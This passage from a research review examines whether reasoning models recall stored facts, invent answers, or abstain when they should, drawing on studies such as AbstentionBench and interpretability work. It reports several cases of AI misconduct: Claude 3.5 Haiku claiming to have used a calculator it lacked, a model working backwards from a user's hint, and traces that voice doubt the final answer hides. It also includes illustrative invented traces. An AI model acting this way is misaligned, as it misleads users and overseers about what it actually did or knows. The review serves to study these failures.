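With repeated copies of a filler sentence as its reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain wasn't just due to running the model in its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined.

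Filler never fully matched ordinary reasoning on pass@k, but it came close on single answers, where ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions. Most of the improvement a user would see in one answer may therefore come from the extra computation, and the content of the trace may matter more over many attempts.

Reasoning seems to have helped Gemini recover a stored fact about Mary Engle Pennington. When asked what year she entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on. In its reasoning, it only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. The model also gave the correct year with filler text of similar length, but not with a single "Let me think."

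To test whether the content also helps, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the factual statements from each trace. They removed any that repeated the question or linked it to the correct answer or the model's own answer, then gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. This list recovered most of the improvement in pass@k and did much better than filler of the same length. Removing every fact that mentioned the answer made the list less helpful, but it still beat filler. So part of the benefit came from the answer appearing in the list, even when nothing identified it as the answer.

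The clearest example of a helpful reasoning trace comes from a question about the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, Gemini answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king from the trace and gave Gemini the rest of the list with reasoning off. It answered correctly, but when they gave it filler instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

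They call this factual priming, after the finding in psychology that thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall. The Nepal question isn't a pure example of priming, because listing the kings in order also helps the model count to the tenth. But the model still had to recall Birendra's name, which isn't among the first nine.

### Invented facts along the way

The model itself generates the facts in a trace, so some may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash again, this time with web search, to check the facts in the 100 traces it had generated for each question. They discarded traces that stated no facts or whose facts the checker couldn't confirm or refute, and compared the rest.

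| Correct final answers (%) | Every fact in the trace correct | At least one fact false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4 | 26.4 |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1 | 32.2 |

Much of this difference could come from hard questions, which tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question. They plotted the success rate of traces with false facts against that of traces without them, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. If false facts made no difference, the expected slope would be 1.

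This suggests a much smaller effect than the table does, and even the slopes may exaggerate it. Some success rates are based on as few as ten traces, and that kind of noise flattens a fitted line even when there is no effect. The checker also counted a fact as false if it found no evidence for it, so it could mark true but obscure statements as false. Nobody tested the effect of inserting false facts, so a false fact may be more a symptom of failing recall than a cause of the wrong answer.

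Gekhman and colleagues also simulated a method that keeps only traces whose facts are all correct. It raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Keeping every trace that stated any facts, true or false, raised accuracy to 30.2% and 58.4%, which is more than half of each gain. The method is of limited use to someone with a search engine, who could look up the answer directly. It may be more useful in training, where developers could reward traces for stating correct facts.

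Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, give an example of a harmful reasoning trace. GPT-OSS-20B was asked when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had recognised a researcher. At low reasoning effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", proposed checking the researcher's CV, and mentioned the list of fellows on the AAAI website. It couldn't open either source, but it still wrote "fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong.

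The AAAI trace added confidence but no evidence about the year, whereas each name in the Nepal trace led to the next. But a reader can't treat a plan to look something up as a warning sign, because the Pennington trace also contained one and reached the right answer.

In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with reasoning on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning corrected wrong answers on 11.74% of all questions and made correct answers wrong on 7.50%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 10.22% and 6.27%. Some of these changes may be chance variation between attempts. The researchers found phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure" in many of the traces that made a correct answer wrong, but a model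 may well write the same phrases when it successfully corrects itself.

### Separating stored facts from missing ones

Pass@k can't establish whether a model has stored a particular fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to determine this separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The title refers to the difference between facts a model never stored and facts it stored but can't retrieve.

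To test whether a model had stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. One passage describes how three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money "along with bassist", and the model had to continue with "Bobby Paterson". In a second version, the same text ended with a direct question. The model answered each version eight times with reasoning off. They called the fact encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either version were correct.

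A fact had to pass a harder test to count as known. The model had to answer four questions about it without the passage, getting each one right more than half the time. Two questions asked for the bassist and two asked for the band, in different wordings.

| Share of facts (%) | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 43.5 |
| Encoded, known only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 20.3 |
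| Encoded, not known even with reasoning | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.0 |
| Not encoded, known with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Not encoded, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 |

By this test, the Gemini 3 models and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. GPT-5 had encoded 33.7% of the facts but couldn't recall them without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 64% of those facts, or 21.5% of the total. Across the models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of such facts.

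For facts that a model had not encoded, the paper gives a recovery rate of 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. The detailed results fit the wider range better, since they work out to about 4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% for GPT-5-mini. The rates for the strongest models are rough because those models had so few unencoded facts. Gemini 3 Pro recovered about six of the roughly 40 facts it had not encoded.

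This large difference is good evidence that reasoning mostly retrieves stored facts. In the few cases where reasoning recovered a non-encoded fact, the model may have inferred it, guessed it, or stored it without the encoding test detecting it. The test could also count a fact as encoded when the model had only guessed it from the surrounding text, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude such cases.

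The paper's conclusion that recall is the main bottleneck depends partly on its definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four tests. A model that can name Love and Money's bassist but not Bobby Paterson's band therefore counts as having a recall failure, even though it answers the more natural question correctly.

Calderon and colleagues also tested whether reasoning only makes a model's guesses more varied. In most of the models trained to reason, reasoning made correct answers more consistent, which varied guessing would not do. When they prompted the Gemma 3 models, which lack that training, to reason step by step, most answered more questions correctly at least once but were less consistent. So the benefit may depend on training a model to reason, rather than just prompting it to write more.

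The results on obscure facts are the strongest evidence that a long trace can reflect real recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones.

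Even the "rare" subjects here have Wikipedia pages, which a model has probably seen many times in training. The rare terms in PhantomBench are much more obscure, and reasoning may recover far fewer facts about them.

The two recall studies share some authors at Google, but Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token, whereas random or incorrect first tokens lowered accuracy. The first token is a hint, so some of these corrections could be guesses. But the models also answered most of the same questions correctly without the hint when they reasoned over several attempts.

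### Training models to search their own memory

Developers mostly train reasoning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on trivia instead, rewarding correct final answers. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. On the much harder SimpleQA, it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, a change that was not statistically significant.

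The traces grew slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, but Ma and Hewitt saw no clear improvement in the reasoning. When training corrected an answer, the model often just stated the right answer earlier. The experiment by Yang and colleagues, which prohibited written reasoning, suggests why. Reinforcement learning still raised a Llama model's score on Natural Questions from 30.2% to 46.4%, so training can evidently improve access to stored facts without teaching a model to search for them in writing. The two studies used different models and grading, so their gains aren't directly comparable.

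Rewarding only the final answer also reinforces any false claims in a trace that ends correctly. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tracked such claims in six models. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning traces contained a false claim. After training rewarded a trace, the models' tendency to choose its false claim in a multiple-choice question rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 for false claims in unrewarded traces. Retracting the false claim within the trace made almost no difference.

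The effect is small, and choosing a false statement from a list isn't the same as producing it unprompted. But the effect blurs the distinction between recall and confabulation, since a model may recall something it invented earlier. Repeated attempts could then agree and still all be wrong.

### When nothing is stored

Finding that reasoning recovers stored facts doesn't establish what it does when there is nothing to recover. Zhao and colleagues present a mathematical argument that it can't produce the missing fact. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, where the question gives no clue to the answer. Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model and R its final response after any amount of reasoning. Then:

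I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The response depends on the correct answer only through the model, so it can't contain more information about the answer than the model does. If the model has no information about a birthday, its guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, however long the reasoning trace is.

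The argument assumes that a term's wording gives no clue to its meaning, so reasoning may still help a model interpret a term like "levamisole dermatitis", whose wording does. For an invented term whose name gives no clue, more reasoning is useful only if it leads the model to abstain.

More reasoning can also lead a model to answer wrongly when it would otherwise have declined. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models at different lengths of reasoning. With more reasoning, the share of SimpleQA questions that GPT-OSS-20B answered wrongly rose 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined with less reasoning. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but in 93% of the cases where an error disappeared, it declined to answer rather than giving the right answer.

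When GPT-5-mini had a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy on questions about hard-to-find information from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, more reasoning left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues' results don't contradict the evidence for recall, because they come from comparing longer reasoning with shorter, while Gekhman and colleagues mainly compared reasoning with no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues accept that turning reasoning on can help, and their results suggest that the benefit usually levels off as the trace gets longer.

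The experiments on recovering stored facts all used questions about real things, so their success rates don't apply to the invented terms that reasoning models explained as real in PhantomBench. The answers tested were also short, such as a name or a year, whereas an explanation of a term can mix recalled and invented claims.

Checking the facts in a trace helps only a little in judging the answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, nearly 59% of the traces in which every fact was correct still ended in a wrong answer, and about a quarter of those with a false fact ended in a right one. Knowing where the term came from is more useful. If it has a Wikipedia page, a frontier model has probably stored something about it and may well be retrieving that in a long trace. If it came from an unpublished document or was made up, the model has nothing to retrieve, even if it produces a similar trace. People who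 ask a model about an unfamiliar term often don't know which is the case, and they can't tell from the trace alone.

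## How training affects saying "I don't know": AbstentionBench

When a model has no stored facts about a term, its best answer is usually "I don't know." Whether it gives that answer depends partly on what developers reward in training and in the tests they use to compare models.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam that encourages students to bluff. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected scores are:

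answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

Any guess with a chance of being right therefore beats abstaining, even a guess at a stranger's birthday. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, and that each wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then:

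p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So a model gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above the stated threshold.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but that would put the threshold at two thirds.)

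Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a decent answer that contains false claims. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help while the main tests still reward guessing.

The argument shows what a model should do if only its score matters. It doesn't show that any particular model learned to guess for this reason. The incentive to guess is also tiny when p is tiny, and for an invented term p is zero, so guessing and abstaining score the same. But a test with only answerable questions never rewards a model for noticing that a term is invented.

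### Facts that appear only once

Models also produce false facts before anyone rewards them for answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear exactly once, a base model, which has only learned to predict that text, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, about a fifth of further birthdays will probably belong to people the sample never mentioned. A base model imitates its training text, which normally states a date, so it will state a date for these people too, even though it has no information from which to work out the right one.

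With at least 99% probability, their theorem guarantees:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities a model assigns and how often things occur in the text. For a perfectly calibrated model and s = 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion examples, but under 8% with a million.

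The theorem applies only to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where nothing in the question helps to predict the answer. The meaning of "levamisole dermatitis" isn't arbitrary in this sense, because the words hint at it. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each question has only one correct answer, which can be written in only one way. An invented term is much like the birthday of someone the text never mentioned, but the theorem concerns the average error over questions like those in training, not the error on any single question.

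The theorem also doesn't show that a finished chatbot must confabulate. A developer could build a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know". It would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text poorly.

According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier version of the theory counted any statement in the source documents as a fact, whether or not it was true. By that definition, a model that accurately repeated the planted papers on bixonimania would not be hallucinating.

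### Twenty datasets of unanswerable questions

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sorted these into six types:

- **Unknown answer:** which country will host the 2050 Olympics.
- **False premise:** when *Game of Thrones* is coming to Netflix, when nobody has scheduled it.
- **Out-of-date knowledge:** the current audience score for the latest season of a television series.
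- **Subjective question:** who the most innovative living inventor is.
- **Missing context:** how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight.
- **Unclear intent:** when "we" last missed a basketball tournament, without naming the team.

Questions about invented terms fit best in AbstentionBench's false-premise category, and one of the biology datasets asks about fictional species. But most of the benchmark tests whether a model notices something missing from a question rather than a gap in its own knowledge.

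The datasets also include answerable questions, so the researchers could check whether models abstained too often, which isn't possible with PhantomBench's invented terms or BullshitBench alone. Most models rarely abstained when they should have answered. A small Llama model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The table gives averages across the datasets, with two OpenAI models for comparison.

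| Model | Correct answers (%) | Abstained when it should (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen 2.5 with reasoning training) | 80 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B (Llama 3.3 with reasoning training) | 81 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 69 |
| o1 (a reasoning model) | 80 | 66 |

Reasoning training made s1.1 and R1 Distill more accurate than the Qwen and Llama models they were built from, but cut abstention by 28 and 20 percentage points respectively. AbstentionBench's headline drop of 24% is the average of these, so it means percentage points. The relative drops were 39% and 30%. Abstention fell even on mathematics, where the reasoning models should have been best at recognizing that a problem lacked a necessary number. They often made up the missing information instead.

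OpenAI's o1 abstained almost as often as GPT-4o, so not all reasoning models score as badly as s1.1. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of the relevant questions at 8 billion parameters, 64% at 70 billion and 68% at 405 billion.

Part of the measured drop could come from the test procedure. After each reasoning trace, the researchers added text such as "Final Answer:" to make the model finish, which also nudged it to give an answer. They didn't add this text for the ordinary models.

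Letting models reason longer before answering generally didn't improve abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 write up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another. Results for o1 were mixed. On science questions with the context removed, it abstained 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

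*HalluWorld* (2026) tested newer models on questions about a simulated grid world and found that more reasoning had little overall effect on error rates. GPT-5.5's error rate was between 4.8% and 5.0% at every level of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum, and its error rate on questions about causes rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. In PhantomBench, by contrast, Jung and Gonen found that GPT-OSS-20B explained fewer invented terms at medium reasoning effort than at low.

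Kirichenko and colleagues tested a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, that told models not to guess without enough evidence and to challenge nonsensical or mistaken questions. It made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, with no significant increase in needless abstention. So the models had some ability to abstain that they didn't use by default, as did GPT-5, which accepted fewer fabricated medical details after a warning. The reasoning traces also contained doubts that the final answers left out, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models internally recognize that a problem is unsolvable without saying so.

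### Imitation or reinforcement learning?

Developers train models to reason in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples, often reasoning traces from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts and a program rewards the good ones.

AbstentionBench provides more evidence that imitation reduces abstention than that reinforcement learning does, because s1.1 and R1 Distill both learned to reason by imitating traces. To study reinforcement learning, the researchers used Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The 70-billion-parameter version abstained on 57% of the relevant questions after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after training on people's preferences between answers, and 66% after reinforcement learning. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 43%, 53% and 51%. The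 fall at the last stage, which Kirichenko and colleagues emphasise, is small compared with the ten-point rise after preference training.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) test reinforcement learning more directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small models on about 40,000 answerable maths problems. The training reward was one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, which is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

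All four models refused unanswerable questions less often after training. On unanswerable maths problems, one Qwen model said "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three ended at 1% or less. Since the models already had the instruction and the option, the drop is good evidence that a right-or-wrong reward can itself reduce abstention.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied a related failure in models that use software tools. They asked for things a model can get only from a tool, such as the current time in a particular village, but gave it either no tools or one irrelevant tool. A model failed if it invented a tool or used the irrelevant one. This is a little like explaining an invented term, because the model acts as if it has something it lacks.

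With no tools available, Qwen2.5-7B failed 34.8% of the time. This rose to 41.4% after reinforcement learning on tool use without written reasoning, and to 90.2% when the same training also required it to reason first. Failures also rose during reinforcement learning on school maths problems, which involved no tools.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated with the reasoning step more than with reinforcement learning in general. But the reasoning version also learned the training task much better, with a final score of 0.45 against 0.28, and a model that has learned more about calling tools may be more likely to call one. Switching reasoning on in Qwen3 models, with no further training, raised the failure rate when no tools were available only from 4.1% to 5.4% at 8 billion parameters and from 5.1% to 8.8% at 32 billion.

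Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, measured truthfulness instead of abstention. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of the questions truthfully, while the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% truthfully. R1 also did worse than V3 on two other tests. Small models trained to imitate R1's traces did far worse than ordinary models of the same size. But o1 was more truthful than GPT-4o on all three tests, which again suggests the effect depends on how a developer trains the model.

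Their explanation is that when a model always gives the same wrong answer, every attempt scores zero under a right-or-wrong reward, so training has nothing to reinforce and the model can stay confidently wrong. This can explain why a false belief survives training. It explains the loss of abstention less well, because a model that always said "I don't know" would also score zero every time, and training would again have nothing to reinforce. Abstention probably declines because the model sometimes guesses correctly and training reinforces those guesses.

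### Why one study found an improvement

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about models trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. All four such models they tested gave more correct answers than their ordinary counterparts on two sets of factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Models that had only one of these stages mostly did worse. One that had only reinforcement learning fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

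Models could produce these results while abstaining less, because Yao and colleagues counted only correct answers. Suppose that before training, a model answers 25 of 100 questions correctly and 35 wrongly, and declines 40. After training, it answers 28 correctly and 62 wrongly, and declines 10. Its accuracy has improved, but it now gives nearly twice as many wrong answers. This could be why DeepSeek-R1 looks better than V3 in one study and less truthful in another, though the two studies also used different questions.

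One of the four comparisons uses the same model, Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched on and off, so it doesn't test training. The model's accuracy on TriviaQA was four points higher with reasoning on, and better recall of stored facts would explain that.

The two-stage result suggests that the losses in R1 Distill and similar models come partly from incomplete training. Both of *AbstentionBench*'s matched models are in the imitation-only group. But a two-stage model could recall more facts and also be more willing to guess, which can't be detected from accuracy alone. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the effect of complete training as unresolved. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons.

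### Rewarding "I don't know"

If the reward causes the problem, changing it should help. Shi and colleagues repeated their training with 10% of the maths problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares the models after ordinary reinforcement learning and after training on this mixture.

| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable maths (%) | "I don't know" on unanswerable factual questions (%) | Correct on a 2023 maths competition (%) |
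|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 15 → 12 |

Three of the four models learned to abstain on most of the unanswerable questions. The smallest barely changed on maths and needed a training mixture with 30% unanswerable problems. The largest losses in accuracy were on the maths competition, which has only 40 questions. No model lost more than five points on any of the other four maths tests.

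The gains on factual questions are harder to interpret because all the answerable questions in Shi and colleagues' evaluation were maths problems. They see the gains as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything outside maths would also have scored 99% on the unanswerable factual questions. Ruling this out would require asking the same model factual questions that it could answer before training.

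The new reward also leaves part of the old incentive to guess in place. "I don't know" still gets no reward when a problem is answerable but the model can't solve it. Abstaining has the higher expected reward only when, by the model's estimate, the question is more likely to be unanswerable than the model's answer is to be right. This may train a model to reject an invented term, but it doesn't reward saying "I don't know" about an unfamiliar real one. The penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose would cover both cases, because it depends only on the chance that the answer is right.

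OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems by removing or changing information in real problems. When two of the researchers checked a sample, about 13% had not come out as intended. Training on those may have taught the models to give up on some problems they could have solved.

Li and Ng changed the reward to cover the reasoning as well as the final answer. They used a program to check each sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages, rewarding supported sentences and penalising contradicted ones. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 65.2% to 89.5% on school maths. This method rewards true statements, not abstention. It also needs a passage to check against, so it couldn't be used in the same way for an invented term, about which no reliable passage exists.

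Other remedies had greater drawbacks or little effect. When Yin and colleagues trained a model to prefer responses that didn't invent tools, it invented fewer but became substantially worse at using real ones. Telling the model in the prompt not to invent tools made only a marginal difference, smaller than the system prompt's effect in *AbstentionBench*.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, makes the same criticism of ordinary scoring as Kalai and colleagues. Its test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, deducts points for wrong answers. When the firm launched it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

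The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which it defines as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

A model that never abstains has a rate of 100%, and one that abstains whenever it would have been wrong has a rate of 0%.

A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many false answers, because it counts only the questions a model doesn't get right. In 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an overall score of 43, one point behind the leader, GPT-6 Astra. That score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable was wrong on about 24% of the questions, or nearly three quarters of those it didn't get right. A model that got 20% right and guessed wrong on 30% of the rest would give just as many wrong answers.

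A low rate doesn't show knowledge either, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. The lowest rate in the same results was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny non-reasoning model.

The hallucination rates that developers publish may not be comparable with AA-Omniscience rates, because they may measure something different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first published a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% the same afternoon. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%.

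The questions in AA-Omniscience have known answers, so they test whether a model admits a gap in its knowledge. A model that does this well may still explain an invented term when the question is worded as if the term exists, as the questions about meaning in PhantomBench were.

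## Whether the written reasoning shows that an answer is a guess

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues compared the steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote for three maths problems with the features active inside the model as it wrote. For the square root of 0.64, the researchers' map of these features showed Haiku finding the square root of 64, which fits the steps it wrote.

Haiku can't directly calculate the cosine of 23,423. When a problem required that value, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave an answer. The map showed no sign of a calculation, so the answer was apparently a guess.

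In another version, the user claimed to have solved the problem by hand and gotten 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. But the map showed that Haiku had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. The true cosine is about 0.755 (for an angle in radians), so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place, and a reader who checked that step would have found nothing suspicious.

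The evidence is strongest for the backwards working. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for 4, 5 and division by 5 in Haiku itself, its answer moved away from 0.8. They also changed the number in the user's hint. Haiku's working on the cosine problem then ended at whatever number the user had suggested, but it always got 8 for the square root of 64, despite some second-guessing.

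The evidence that Haiku guessed the cosine is weaker, because it rests on finding no sign of a calculation in an incomplete map of the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues note that Haiku could have favoured likely digits, since the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1. The map also doesn't show why Haiku attended to the user's hint, and the researchers chose problems where they already had a clear guess about the result. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, adds that people need a few hours to understand the map for a prompt of tens of words. A reasoning model's trace can be thousands of words long.

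### Three ways a trace can mislead

Suppose someone asks a reasoning model about "entermolecule chemistry", one of PhantomBench's invented terms, and mentions that the term came up in a lecture on digestion. The model answers that this is the study of large molecules in the gut. The traces below are illustrations, not real model output.

| What goes wrong | Illustrative trace |
|---|---|
| The model presents a guess as a memory | "I remember this from biochemistry textbooks. It's the study of large molecules in the gut." |
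| The model notes a doubt that its answer leaves out | "I can't place this term, and it may not exist. But the user wants a definition, so I'll go with large molecules in the gut." |
| The model gives reasons that did not produce the answer | "'Enter-' is from the Greek for intestine, so this must be about large molecules in the gut." (The model actually took the gut from the mention of digestion.) |

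Reading the trace reveals a guess only when it contains doubt that the answer omits. The wording of the other two traces doesn't show that anything is wrong. A reader would have to know that the term is invented to recognize the false memory. Someone could test the false reasons by asking again and mentioning a lecture on brewing instead, much as Lindsey and colleagues changed the hint.

### Guesses presented as memories

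Haiku's calculator is an example of a model claiming to have done something it didn't do. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode off. The model was asked to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. For n = 2, it tried one set of numbers, which didn't work. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, but its working contained no such examination. Its final answer, n = 1, was correct. When the researchers showed the same model this step in a separate chat, it judged the step obviously invalid.

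A claimed memory is harder to check than a claimed calculation, because a reader can redo the mathematics but "I remember this from textbooks" has no steps to redo. That claim must be false if the term is invented, but it could be true if the term is real and obscure, so the reader has to look the term up.

A model can also do the reverse and present something it remembers as something it worked out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models to forecast events and told them to use only information available before January 2023. The models had probably seen the outcomes of some of these events in training, while the others happened after training ended. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score:

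Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

If the models had set aside what they knew, they should have done equally well on both groups of events. When they reasoned step by step, the three reasoning models scored 0.097 points higher on the events from before their training ended, and the other six scored 0.067 points higher. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' traces did not mention anything after January 2023.

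Li and colleagues have good evidence that the gap did not arise because the later questions were harder. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on events too recent for either model's training data. So a trace that reads like pure inference can lead to an answer that depends on memory, and a model could likewise recall a definition and then appear to derive it from the parts of the word.

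### Doubts that the answer leaves out

Gostev saw GPT-5.4 question a premise in its trace and then write some 20 paragraphs trying to solve the problem anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models identify a problem with a question but answer it anyway. The researchers gave two reasoning models questions that lacked necessary information, including maths problems, history and science questions, and medical cases. They used a language model to judge whether each trace identified the missing information, which they called detection, and checked its judgements against human labels. They separately recorded whether the reasoning model abstained in its final answer.

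The DeepSeek model detected the problem in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%. For the Qwen model, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. Gu and colleagues divide one by the other:

abstention after detection = share of answers that abstain ÷ share of traces that detect the problem

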